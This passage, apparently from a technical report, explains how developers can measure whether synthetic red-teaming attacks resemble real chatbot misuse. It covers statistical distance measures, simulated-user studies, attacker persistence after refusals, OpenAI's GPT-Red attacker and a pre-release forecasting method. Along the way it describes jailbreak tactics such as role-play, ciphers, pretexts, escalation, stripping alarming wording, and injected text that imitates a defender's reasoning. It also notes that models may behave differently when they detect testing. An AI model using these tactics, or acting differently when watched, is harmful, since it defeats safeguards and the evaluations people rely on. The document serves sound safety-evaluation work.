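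The correction breaks down for very rare tactics. A labeller with a specificity of 95 percent will mark about 5 percent of attempts even if none use the tactic, so an observed share of 4 percent would give a corrected share below zero. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, warns of this problem for anything that occurs about once in 1,000 records. It applied the correction only to reports selected by an earlier screening stage, 78.2 percent of which were real cases. A developer could likewise use a broad filter to find possible examples of a rare tactic and have people read them all, along with a random sample of the attempts the filter rejected.

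## Measuring how far synthetic attacks are from real ones

Once real and synthetic attempts have labels from the same list, a developer can calculate how much the two sets differ. The tactic labels are a sensible place to start because the forecast success rate depends directly on them. The developer can then compare the text itself, since the sets may differ in ways the labels don't cover.

### Total variation distance

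If p(t) is a tactic's share of real attempts and q(t) is its share of synthetic ones, the total variation distance between the two mixes is

TV = ½ × Σ |p(t) − q(t)|,

summed over all tactics. It is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no tactics in common. In the opening section's five-tactic table, the shares differ by 20, 20, 0, 50 and 10 percentage points. Half of the total is 50 points, so the distance is 0.50. This means that half of the synthetic attempts would need a different tactic to reproduce the real mix. As in a forecast, each common combination of tactics counts as a separate category.

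The distance limits how much a wrong mix can distort the success rate. If each tactic works equally well in both sets, the overall rates can differ by at most

TV × (highest success rate of any tactic − lowest success rate of any tactic).

For the table, that is 0.50 × (12 − 1), or 5.5 percentage points. The actual gap is 2.5 points. A wrong mix matters less when all tactics work about equally well. In the Italian student challenge, Giarrusso and colleagues found success rates ranging from 9.4 percent for encoding and other disguises to 17.2 percent for the most effective family of tactics. If every attempt used just one of those families, a distance of 0.50 could shift the overall rate by at most 3.9 points.

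Rare tactics barely affect total variation. A tactic that makes up 1 in 1,000 real attempts and never appears in the synthetic set adds at most 0.001. That's fine for forecasting an average, but not for a claim about the most effective attack. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict how often the most effective of up to 90,000 later queries will work. One query in 90,000 would change the total variation by about 0.00001. The paper's better method underestimated the most effective query's chance of working 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the alternative.

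### Coverage in both directions

Coverage is the share of real attempts whose tactic also appears in the synthetic set:

coverage = Σ p(t), summed over tactics with q(t) > 0.

Swapping the two sets gives the share of synthetic attempts whose tactic appears in the reference set. If this share is low, many of the synthetic attacks use tactics that nobody in the reference set tried. Those attacks don't belong in a forecast of ordinary misuse, though they can still expose weaknesses. Low coverage means that the test misses tactics that do appear in the reference set.

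In the five-tactic table, coverage is 100 percent in both directions even though the total variation distance is 0.50, because coverage ignores proportions. Coverage does show how much a missing tactic matters. Removing professional pretexts would eliminate only 5 percent of the synthetic attempts but lower coverage to 75 percent.

A tactic counts as covered after a single synthetic attempt, which is too generous. If a tactic works 10 percent of the time and the program tries it ten times, there is a 35 percent chance that every attempt fails. A developer should set a minimum number of attempts before counting a tactic as covered.

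Some researchers report the variety of a program's attacks instead. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4o label each attack with its dominant tactic from WildTeaming's list of 35. It then calculated an effective number of tactics, 2<sup>H</sup>, where H = −Σ q(t) log₂ q(t) and q(t) is the share of attacks labeled with tactic t. This equals the number of tactics used when all are equally common and is lower when a few dominate. The paper's self-play attacker had an effective 4.6 tactics, and a comparison attacker had 1.9. Numbers this low suggest that coverage may be poor, but a high number wouldn't show that the attacks resemble real ones. A program that used all 35 tactics equally often would score 35, and real attackers almost certainly don't use them equally often.

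### Tactics that nobody has seen yet

Coverage can only include tactics that are in the reference set. To estimate how many future attempts will use others, a developer can use a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) introduces the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws balls, putting each one back, and wants to know the chance that the next ball will be a new colour. The observed shares imply that the chance is zero, since they already add up to 100 percent. The Good-Turing estimate is

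chance of an unseen tactic ≈ (number of tactics seen exactly once) ÷ (number of attempts).

If 20 of 500 real attempts each use a tactic that appears in no other attempt, about 4 percent of future attempts will use a tactic not yet seen. This is because an attempt picked at random from the 500 has a 20 in 500 chance of using a tactic missing from the other 499.

The estimate can be far off when the sample is small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its average squared error is at most about 0.62/n, where n is the number of attempts. That allows a typical error of up to 3.5 percentage points for 500 attempts, nearly as large as the 4 percent estimate, and up to 1.1 points for 5,000. The error is smaller for most populations, but *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) shows that no method can guarantee a small error relative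 to the true chance for every population. If no tactic appeared exactly once, the estimate would be zero, even though a new tactic could still turn up the next day.

The formula also assumes that each observation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, as in the setting that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes. But attackers copy one another, and a new model or safeguard can change their tactics within days. If someone sends the same unusual attack three times, it no longer counts as a tactic seen once, which lowers the estimate, so it's safer to include only one attempt per person. A developer can test whether the distribution is stable by calculating the estimate from the first half of the collection period and counting new tactics in the second half.

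The result also depends on the labels. Few of WildTeaming's 35 broad tactics would appear only once, but many of its 5,688 narrow clusters would. A developer should use the same list of labels for this estimate as for the forecast.

Even an accurate estimate doesn't show how well the unseen tactics work. Suppose attempts with known tactics succeed 6.25 percent of the time and 4 percent of future attempts use unseen ones. The overall success rate will be 6 percent if the unseen tactics never work and 10 percent if they always do.

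### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

A classifier two-sample test can find differences that the labels leave out. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps:

1. Combine equal numbers of real and synthetic attempts, marking each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and divide them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the source.
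4. Calculate its accuracy on the test set, which is the number of correct predictions divided by n, the number of test attempts.
5. Check whether the accuracy is higher than chance would explain.

If both sets come from the same population, the classifier's accuracy on n test attempts approximately follows a normal distribution with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). With 1,000 test attempts, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so chance alone would produce an accuracy above 52.6 percent about 5 percent of the time.

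The best possible accuracy is ½ + TV/2, where TV is measured over all the information the classifier can use. Given only the tactic labels from the five-tactic table, a classifier could reach at most 75 percent, by labeling encoding attacks "synthetic" and everything else "real". Given the full text, a classifier might reach 99 percent by detecting that the program always uses perfect punctuation, even if the tactic mixes were identical.

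Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran into this problem when they tested whether classifiers could distinguish photographs from generated images. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, however good the images looked, because the generators had left faint checkerboard patterns. When the researchers converted all the images into features from a network trained on ordinary photographs, the tests could separate better generators from worse ones.

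A developer can do something similar by running the test twice, once on the raw text and once on descriptions of what the attacker did. The descriptions can still carry some style. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, a simple classifier distinguished real users from simulated ones 90.9 to 99.6 percent of the time using only descriptions of their behaviour, but those descriptions covered tone and politeness as well as how people made requests. Reading the attempts that the classifier was most confident about should show whether it relied on the attacker's tactics or on tone and politeness.

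The test needs a fairly large reference set. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 55 percent would give a significant result only 41 percent of the time with 200 test attempts, but 94 percent of the time with 1,000. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that the test can't use the training attempts to calculate accuracy, and that it loses information by counting only right and wrong answers. An older version by Jerome Friedman, described in *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), instead compares the classifier's confidence scores for the two sets. With either version, the developer should remove duplicates before dividing the data into training and test sets, or the classifier may just recognise copies of well-known jailbreaks.

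### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the sets without training a classifier. It requires a kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two attempts are. The kernel usually compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces so that similar texts get similar numbers. In words, the formula in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) is

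MMD² = average similarity of two real attempts + average similarity of two synthetic attempts − 2 × average similarity of a real and a synthetic attempt.

If the real and synthetic attempts come from the same population, a real attempt resembles a synthetic one as much, on average, as it resembles another real one, so the terms cancel except for sampling noise.

The simplest kernel scores 1 if two attempts use the same tactic and 0 if they don't. In the five-tactic table, two random real attempts share a tactic 27 percent of the time, two synthetic attempts 37 percent, and a real and a synthetic attempt 15 percent. MMD² is then 0.27 + 0.37 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.34.

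With this kernel, the discrepancy would be zero for any two sets of attacks with the same mix of tactics, however different their wording. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) requires a "characteristic" kernel, one for which the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. But if the kernel compares embeddings, that guarantee applies only to the distributions of embeddings. An embedding might hardly change when an attacker adds a professional pretext, which can be a single clause in a long message.

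MMD also has no natural units, so 0.34 from one kernel can't be compared with 0.34 from another. To see whether a value is larger than chance would produce, a developer can shuffle the "real" and "synthetic" labels many times and recalculate MMD each time.

### MAUVE

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, introduced a score for how closely machine-written text resembles human text. The method embeds every text, sorts the embeddings into clusters, and calculates each cluster's share of the human texts (P) and of the machine texts (Q). It then uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

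KL(P‖R) = Σ P(j) × log[P(j) ÷ R(j)],

summed over clusters j, which is large when R gives little weight to clusters that are common in P. The divergence is infinite if P uses a cluster that R lacks. To avoid this, Pillutla and colleagues compare P and Q with mixtures of the two, R<sub>λ</sub> = λP + (1 − λ)Q. For each λ between 0 and 1, they plot a point with the coordinates

exp[−c × KL(Q‖R<sub>λ</sub>)] and exp[−c × KL(P‖R<sub>λ</sub>)],

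where c is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve. It is 1 if P and Q are identical and approaches 0 as they separate.

The coordinate with Q drops when the program writes things that people don't, and the one with P drops when it misses things that people write. The curve therefore measures the degree of coverage in both directions, but the final score combines the two. A program that only role-plays and one that adds bizarre ciphers to a realistic mix could get the same MAUVE score for opposite reasons.

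As with MMD, MAUVE's result depends on what the embeddings represent. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) found that MAUVE's clusters were sensitive to changes in syntax and coherence but not to several surface-level changes. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) tested older embeddings that give a word the same numbers in every context, and the scores still ranked text generators much as human judges did, with a correlation of at least 0.93. These results support using MAUVE to judge the quality of ordinary text, but they don't establish that its clusters correspond to attack tactics.

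### When text and behaviour disagree

Two studies of ordinary conversations show that text similarity scores can mislead in either direction. In *GEMCo*, Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) wanted a publishable substitute for confidential German email counselling. They collected 86 conversations that counsellors had invented or conducted with trained role-players, and compared them with 124 real ones. Both sets had nearly the same mix of counsellors' strategies and clients' emotions. But on MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are, the raw messages in the two sets scored only 0.560, compared with 0.940 for random halves of the real data.

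Message length has a large effect on this score. When Steigerwald and colleagues compared the shorter half of the real messages with the longer half, MAUVE fell to 0.060. Length didn't explain everything, since the role-played conversations scored 0.195 before the researchers matched lengths and 0.196 afterwards. Still, an automated attacker that used the same mix of tactics as real attackers could get a very low MAUVE score just by writing long messages.

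*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap* reports the opposite result. When GPT-5.4 played users with coding problems, the raw conversations scored 0.862 for similarity to real ones, but descriptions of the users' behaviour in the same conversations scored only 0.223. The simulator took its goals from the real conversations, so the simulated and real conversations were about the same problems and shared much of their vocabulary. A developer who gives an attacking program real attackers' goals could see the same false resemblance, even if the real attackers use role-play and the program escalates gradually.

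A low score on raw text with a close match on tactics therefore suggests a difference in style or length, which may or may not affect the success rate. A close match on raw text with a poor match on tactics is more worrying for a forecast, because the developer needs to get the tactics right.

### How far apart two real sets are

To interpret any of these numbers, the developer needs to know how far apart two sets of real attempts would be, since even random samples from the same population differ. If two samples come from the real mix in the five-tactic table, their average total variation distance is about 0.10 with 100 attempts in each and 0.03 with 1,000. With 35 equally common tactics, it would be about 0.3 with 100 attempts in each, so a synthetic set could look very unrealistic just because the samples were small.

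Steigerwald and colleagues measured this noise by splitting their 124 real conversations into random halves 1,000 times. For each split they calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where M is the average of the two distributions. With base-2 logarithms it runs from 0 to 1, and it would be 0.27 for the five-tactic table. For counsellors' strategies, the halves differed by 0.0016 on average. The substitute conversations differed from the real ones by 0.0035, more than 96 percent of the splits.

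That comparison slightly overstated the noise, because halves of 62 conversations vary more than the sets of 86 and 124 that the researchers wanted to compare. When they drew random samples of those sizes from the real data, 95 percent of the differences were below 0.0020, so a difference of 0.0035 was clearly more than noise. A developer should also match sample sizes, and split the data by account so that one person's attempts don't end up in both halves and make them look too similar.

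Comparing random halves of a real dataset measures only sampling noise, while comparing two real sources also captures differences between users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap* paired each real conversation with one from a different user who had a similar goal. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Even the closest of the 24 simulators differed from real users far more, with divergences of 0.246 for coding and 0.411 for writing.

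A developer could likewise compare a public chat log with its own. If the two are 0.30 apart in total variation, a synthetic set that is also 0.30 from the developer's log is about as good a substitute as the public log. Both could still be poor guides to the product's attackers.

### Effect size and statistical significance

A significant result means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, while the effect size measures how large the difference is. With enough data, even trivial differences become significant. A classifier that scores 50.5 percent on 100,000 test attempts has found a real difference, but it is too small to matter for most forecasts.

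Steigerwald and colleagues measured effect size with Cramér's V. For two sets, V is √(χ²/N), where χ² is the standard statistic for comparing category counts and N is the total number of observations. V was 0.07 for their counselling strategies. If both sets in the five-tactic table were the same size, V would be about 0.58 for that table. With five tactics, a V of 0.07 isn't significant in 1,000 attempts but is highly significant in 10,000, although the size of the difference is the same.

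Small samples cause the opposite mistake. Finding "no significant difference" between 50 real and 50 synthetic attempts tells a developer very little. Before measuring the distance, the developer should decide how large a distance it can accept, based on how far off the success rate could be without undermining its safety claim. It should then report the distance with an uncertainty range.

Testing every tactic separately also produces false alarms. If the two sets have identical mixes and the developer tests 35 tactics at the 5 percent level, one or two will probably look different by chance. Steigerwald and colleagues limited the expected share of false findings to 10 percent by using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sets stricter thresholds.

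### How Jailbreak-Zero measures fidelity

In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) built a program that takes a description of a prohibited category and writes thousands of attacks for it. As part of the design, they measure both the attacks' success rate and their "fidelity", which is how closely the attacks match a chosen distribution, normally real users' prompts.

Their measure uses perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small older model, on users' prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of shared chatbot conversations. They then calculated

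fidelity = average over policy categories of (perplexity of real prompts ÷ perplexity of generated prompts).

A score of 1 means the generated prompts are as predictable as the real ones. The table shows results for attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, where an attack counted as successful only if all five of the model's replies were unsafe. The last column estimates the number of distinct topics in up to 1,000 successful attacks per category.

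| How the program wrote its attacks | Success rate | Fidelity | Distinct topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 21.1% | 0.475 | 196 |
| Prompting, with 20% weight on the model of user prompts | 12.6% | 0.498 | 176 |
| Training for success | 56.2% | 0.433 | 182 |
| Training for success and fidelity | 50.9% | 0.553 | 169 |

Training for success made the attacks less like users' prompts. Adding training for fidelity reversed this, with a fairly small drop in success. Hu and colleagues sensibly recommend prioritising fidelity when the aim is to estimate realistic violation rates in a product. It's also useful that developers can choose the balance between fidelity and success.

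But ShareGPT contains ordinary prompts, so a high score means that an attack resembles ordinary chat, not necessarily a real misuse attempt. Real attacks that use ciphers would probably score low. The method allows the scoring model to be trained on a reference set of real attempts, which would help.

Perplexity also doesn't measure whether the program reproduces the whole range of users' prompts, so a program that repeatedly sent one very common prompt could score above 1. In the table, the highest fidelity comes with the fewest topics. Hu and colleagues also used the same GPT-2 model to choose the fidelity training examples and to score the result, so some of the improvement may be specific to that model. A classifier test against fresh real prompts would be a useful independent check.

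### Why a small distance doesn't guarantee equal success rates

Even if the tactic mixes match perfectly, the same tactic may work better for one kind of attacker than another. Let r(t) be a tactic's success rate in real attempts and s(t) its success rate in synthetic ones. Then

real rate − synthetic rate = Σ [p(t) − q(t)] × s(t) + Σ p(t) × [r(t) − s(t)].

The sum with p − q is the error from the mix. The sum with r − s is the error from differences in how well each side carries out the same tactics, and total variation doesn't measure it. Suppose the synthetic suite has the real mix from the five-tactic table, but the program's professional pretexts work 20 percent of the time instead of 10. The suite's success rate will be 8.75 percent, while the real rate is 6.25 percent. That error is as large as the one from the original mismatched mix, and reweighting the tactics can't correct it.

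Timing can matter too. In the role-played part of the counselling data, the divergence in counsellors' strategies was 0.0066 over whole conversations but 0.0391 in the last fifth. An attacking program could similarly use the right tactics overall but introduce them too early or too late. Narrower labels, such as separate ones for crude and elaborate pretexts, would catch some of these differences but leave fewer attempts in each category.

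The most direct check is to send real and synthetic attempts with the same tactic and similar goals to the same model and compare how often each kind succeeds. Reliably distinguishing a 10 percent success rate from a 20 percent one takes about 200 attempts of each kind. This check works well for single messages but less well for longer conversations, because the real attacker wrote the later messages in response to a different model's replies, and they may make no sense when the new model replies differently.

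## Checking whether synthetic attackers write and persist like people

Two attempts with the same goal can differ in their opening, wording and length, and these differences can change the result. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, tested 1,000 scenarios about illegal activities on GPT-4o Mini. The last message of each scenario worked 0.7 percent of the time when sent alone and 33.5 percent when sent after four milder messages. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it almost never worked either way.

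The table lists parts of an attempt that a developer can compare between real and synthetic attackers.

| Part of the attempt | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Opening message | Share that state the goal outright, and share copied from a known template |
| Wording | Length, politeness, and share of messages with openly alarming words |
| Reaction to refusal | Shares that reword, add a pretext, insist, ask for something milder or change the subject |
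| Number of turns | The whole distribution for each goal, as well as the average |
| Mistakes | Typing errors, contradictions in a cover story, templates pasted with blanks left in |
| Giving up | Chance of continuing after the first refusal, the second, and so on |
| New accounts | Share of banned users whom the developer can link to a later account |

### Opening messages and alarming words

AdvBench and HarmBench are public lists of harmful requests that researchers often use to test models. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined the most frequent words and phrases in the two lists and found that an unusual number of them openly name a crime or mention avoiding capture. A person hiding their purpose would avoid such language. Many requests are also close copies of one another. At one similarity threshold, only about 11 percent of AdvBench's requests were unique, compared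 with nearly 94 percent of a same-sized sample of school maths problems. In a follow-up test, models that had refused most of the original requests complied with most of them after a language model removed the alarming wording.

Golchin and Wetter both work for Labelbox, a company that sells data to AI developers and could benefit from doubts about free datasets. Their criticism depends on the claim that real attacks hide their intent, are carefully designed to get past filters, and differ from everyday prompts. The works they cite for this are mostly about computer security, social engineering and older kinds of machine learning, and some date from the 1980s and 1990s. The closest to chatbot misuse is a 2022 study in which recruited people attacked a language model. None is a log of people misusing a chatbot of their own accord. Golchin and Wetter also say that even attackers with minimal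 skill rarely use such open language, but they don't count how many do.

Other evidence is mixed. Anthropic's threat reports mention both openly malicious and disguised requests. Creo and colleagues found that jailbreaks are hardly more complex than ordinary chats, which is slight evidence against the idea that real attacks are carefully designed. However, their labels were based on toxicity and would have missed most polite attacks. This evidence supports only the weaker claim that skilled attackers tend to avoid alarming words, while some careless ones use them.

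AdvBench and HarmBench are also easier to defend as lists of goals than as attacks. Li and colleagues' red-teamers, for instance, took their goals from HarmBench and wrote their own messages. The benchmarks' wording becomes a problem when a developer sends the listed requests unchanged and treats the refusals as evidence of how the model would respond to people who disguise their requests.

A developer can check this by counting alarming words in the opening messages of its own reference set. Attempts that classifiers caught will contain more of these words than misuse attempts do overall, so the developer should also count them in attempts that investigators found through outside tips or linked accounts.

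### Sets validated by diversity alone

Kumarappan and Mujoo used GPT-5 to write 1,500 scenarios of five messages each, then validated the set mainly by measuring its variety. They counted 1,175 topics and found that 98.4 percent of the conversations were unique and 96.2 percent escalated steadily. People also checked the automated judge and agreed with it 98.0 percent of the time. But nobody compared the conversations with those of real users.

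Almost the only thing that varies between scenarios is the topic. The 1,000 scenarios about illegal activities share one template, and the 500 about offensive content share another, in which three of the five messages never change. Kumarappan and Mujoo picked these templates because they worked well in trials. Every conversation has exactly five messages, while the students Giarrusso and colleagues studied averaged about three. The program sends its next message regardless of the model's reply, so the conversations contain no reactions to refusals.

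Very high uniqueness could be a sign that a set is unrealistic, because real attackers often copy well-known templates, as WildChat's users did. The near-copies that Golchin and Wetter criticize therefore don't show that AdvBench is unrealistic, but they do mean that its 520 requests provide far fewer than 520 independent tests.

Other checks have the same limitation. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses a simulated user with a persona, a hidden adversarial goal and edits that change its typing. The researchers tested whether its conversations were consistent from run to run, and whether the guidance and typing edits affected which objectives it covered and which failures it detected. A simulator could do well on all these tests without writing like a real person.

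### How simulated users differ from real ones

Most direct comparisons of people with programs that imitate them involve ordinary users. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) summarised the task in each of about 1,000 real chatbot conversations and had simulated users attempt the same tasks. They compared the real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions, including length, errors, emotion and feedback to the chatbot. The table shows some of the results. The last column is the total variation distance between real and simulated feedback, on a scale from 0 to 100.

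| User | Messages per conversation | Words per conversation | Error rate | Distance from real feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 7.01 | 150 | 9.17 | |
| UserLM | 7.43 | 90 | 10.77 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.01 | 418 | 2.06 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.03 | 659 | 9.91 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.32 | 309 | 2.00 | 27.6 |

UserLM, trained on real WildChat messages, came closest to people on feedback. That is encouraging, but some of the test conversations also came from WildChat. UserLM's messages are short partly because a rule made it retry any message outside 3 to 25 words.

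A simulator that matches people on one feature may not match them on others. GPT-5.2 made errors at nearly the human rate but wrote more than four times as many words. GPT-4o mini matched the average number of messages exactly, but across the 16 subject areas Liu and colleagues compared, its conversation lengths correlated only weakly with people's (0.18). The averages were also likely to be similar because every simulated conversation had to last four to ten turns, and the real ones had at least four.

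Liu and colleagues object to the common practice of asking judges whether each simulated conversation looks realistic, because reading conversations one at a time won't reveal unrealistic patterns across them. If nearly all of a thousand simulated users thank the chatbot, the group is unrealistic, even though any one of them would be believable.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 451 people and 31 simulators attempted the same 165 customer-service tasks with the same AI agent. The researchers scored similarity to people from 0 to 100, based on behaviour, task outcomes and ratings. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators, which tended to volunteer information and cooperate when things went wrong. The agent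 succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate people than with real people, but the researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions.

GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1 percent of messages, compared with 8.4 percent for people. An attacker that switched tactics this often could find a weakness that most people would miss. But the researchers counted changes across all messages, not just those after an error, so the figures don't measure reactions to failure. A developer testing simulated attacks should count changes only in messages after a refusal.

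*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more optimistic and concludes that simulators with detailed user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when testing AI assistants. That may be true for purposes such as ranking assistants, even if the simulators get many details of human behaviour wrong, but they would need to get more of those details right to forecast misuse.

None of these results transfers directly to attackers, because Liu and colleagues used only the non-toxic part of WildChat and the customer-service participants had no reason to hide what they wanted. Attack programs could easily err in the other direction by being too aggressive. The methods do transfer, including the use of separate groups of people to measure how much human behaviour varies.

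### Blinded human judgement

To check for differences that nobody has thought to measure, a developer can show people pairs of attempts, one real and one synthetic, and ask which is real.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, ran this kind of test with 360 participants. Each participant read a user's earlier messages and two possible next messages in random order, then picked the one they thought the user had written. On chatbot conversations, participants chose the message from the best simulator 57 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about 5 points. On Reddit discussions, they chose it 50 percent of the time.

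A perfect imitation would score 50 percent, so a result of 57 percent means participants could tell the messages apart to some extent but drew the wrong conclusion, perhaps because the simulator exaggerated whatever they associate with human writing. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in training, where simulators learned to seem "more human" than people to the model judging them, and limited the reward to discourage this. A developer should therefore treat a score well above 50 percent as a mismatch, just like a score well below it.

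A score of exactly 50 percent doesn't prove realism either, because the judges may not be very good. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at least as accurate as the participants in most of Wang and colleagues' comparisons. Before relying on human judges, a developer should check that they can spot some obviously synthetic attempts. Professional abuse investigators would probably do better than the general public, though they mainly know the attackers they have caught.

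Wang and colleagues also trained a simulator to match the content of real users' messages. Its messages became closer to theirs in content, but the automated judge didn't rate them as significantly more human than the original model's. Giving an attack program real attackers' goals may similarly do little to make it write like them.

For attacks, each pair should have the same goal and tactic, or judges may recognise a goal that is more common in one set. It also helps to show judges the opening message before the rest of the conversation. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a similar precaution at Scale AI, where graders rate a request before they see the model's reply, because a harmless reply makes the request look innocent and a dangerous one makes it look malicious. If judges are assessing how an attacker reacts to refusal,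 they need to see the replies, and the same model should have written them in both conversations. Otherwise, differences in style between the models could reveal which conversation is synthetic.

With 200 independent pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Judges should write down what gave each synthetic attempt away, so the developer can count that feature across both sets. Obvious giveaways also matter because models sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave differently.

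### What attackers do after a refusal

Persistence is easier to measure than realism in general. For each refusal number k, a developer can calculate

c<sub>k</sub> = attempts that continue after the kth refusal ÷ attempts that receive a kth refusal.

Small differences in persistence can have a large effect on the success rate. If each try succeeds with probability p, every failure is a refusal, and the attacker continues after each refusal with probability c, the chance of eventual success is

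p ÷ [1 − c(1 − p)].

If p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 5 percent, attackers who continue after half of their refusals succeed 9.5 percent of the time, and those who continue after 90 percent succeed 34.5 percent of the time. A program that keeps trying until it succeeds or has made ten tries succeeds 40.1 percent of the time.

A simulator with a single continuation probability c will usually be wrong, because people differ in how persistent they are. Suppose 80 percent of attackers continue after a refusal 30 percent of the time, the other 20 percent continue 90 percent of the time, and the model refuses everything. Overall, 42 percent continue after the first refusal, 56 percent of those continue after the second, and 72 percent of those continue after the third. The rate rises because the less persistent attackers drop out sooner, not because anyone becomes more determined.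 About 17 percent of attackers continue after all three refusals, compared with 7 percent in a simulation that uses 42 percent throughout.

Human attackers also vary in skill. In a user study described in *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), experts were more likely to get detailed prohibited answers, while some novices failed on every attempt. A program that repeatedly simulates one competent attacker can't reproduce that range.

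To estimate c<sub>k</sub>, a developer needs all the attempts that met a refusal, including those that ended at the refusal. *JailbreakHunter* (2024), which describes a tool for finding jailbreaks in chat logs, includes a search of WildChat for conversations in which the model refused at first and produced harmful content several messages later. These conversations are good examples of how people persist, but an estimate based on them alone would imply that everyone does, because the search leaves out the people who gave up.

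An attempt may also stop for reasons other than the attacker giving up. The attacker may have succeeded, reached a message limit, lost their account, or still been active when the developer exported the log. Attempts that the log or the product cut off before the person could respond shouldn't count as decisions to stop. People may return the next day in a new chat, so the developer has to link conversations from the same account within a chosen time window.

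The model's replies also affect persistence. People may respond differently to a flat refusal than to a partial answer, so real and synthetic attackers should face the same model where possible. If they can't, the developer can at least compare how the two groups respond to similar kinds of refusal. The setting affects persistence too. Creo and colleagues found that conversations from two red-teaming events, held at the same hacker conference in successive years, differed in length by a Cliff's delta of 0.45, a bigger gap than they found between most of the very different groups they compared.

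There is much less evidence about banned users. *MasterKey* (2023) reports that repeated failed jailbreaks led to account suspensions on Ernie, the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot, which made extensive testing impractical. Most attack programs don't face this problem because they start each conversation afresh, as if the attacker had unlimited accounts.

Only the developer can see whether banned users return. It can look for new accounts that share payment details, a device or distinctive wording with a banned one. This estimate could be too low, because careful people avoid leaving such links, or too high, because family members and colleagues share devices. It's still better than assuming that everyone comes back or that nobody does.

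### GPT-Red and the difference between strength and resemblance

OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026, is a very strong attacker, but its training explains why that strength doesn't make it resemble a person. OpenAI trained it from GPT-5.5 by self-play, in which an attacker and its defenders improve by competing. An attack that breaks the rules earns no reward.

Wallace and colleagues reward a jailbreak according to how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful one possible. They filter out implausible conversations, as well as attacks that already contain the prohibited content and only ask for something like a translation. An attack that passes both filters gets no extra reward for being more typical of what people write.

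Early in training on prompt injection, GPT-Red made crude attempts to override the defender's instructions. It later learned to write text that looks like the defender's own reasoning, which worked far better. The crude attempts are probably closer to what most people would try, so GPT-Red seems to have become less like a typical human attacker in this respect as it improved.

GPT-Red's win over human red-teamers also came from prompt injection, where Wallace and colleagues don't describe using the plausibility filter. They took scenarios from a 2025 public competition, removed the human-written attacks, and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it couldn't practise on the defender, and much better when it could. GPT-Red did best. The tie between GPT-5.5 and the human attackers is only in success rates, and two attackers can succeed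 equally often with completely different attacks.

A strong attacker is still very useful. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack in the competition's dataset, but GPT-Red had a success rate of just under 4 percent against it. The human attacks were fixed and predated the model, so people attacking GPT-5.6 today might sometimes succeed. Neither figure is a forecast of how often they would.

GPT-Red's persistence is also hard to compare with a person's, because only its final attack counts. To make the comparison, a developer would have to count every practice message as a try. A person who practised on the real product would leave their failed attempts in their account history, where monitoring could catch them before the final attack.

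## Testing predictions against what happens after release

All the comparisons so far use attempts that people made against earlier models. A more demanding check is to forecast how often misuse of a new model will succeed, record the forecast before release, and then measure the same rate in production traffic. If the forecast is badly wrong, something about the attacks, the judge or the test setting was unrealistic, even if the similarity scores were good. A correct forecast is weaker evidence that the testing was realistic, because errors can cancel out.

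The closest example is OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which forecasts how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. It does not forecast how often attackers will succeed, but a developer could adapt most of the method to misuse.

### How Deployment Simulation works

In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It has five steps:

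1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any important ones to the list of categories.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each category and count how many replies fall into it. That rate is the forecast.
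5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

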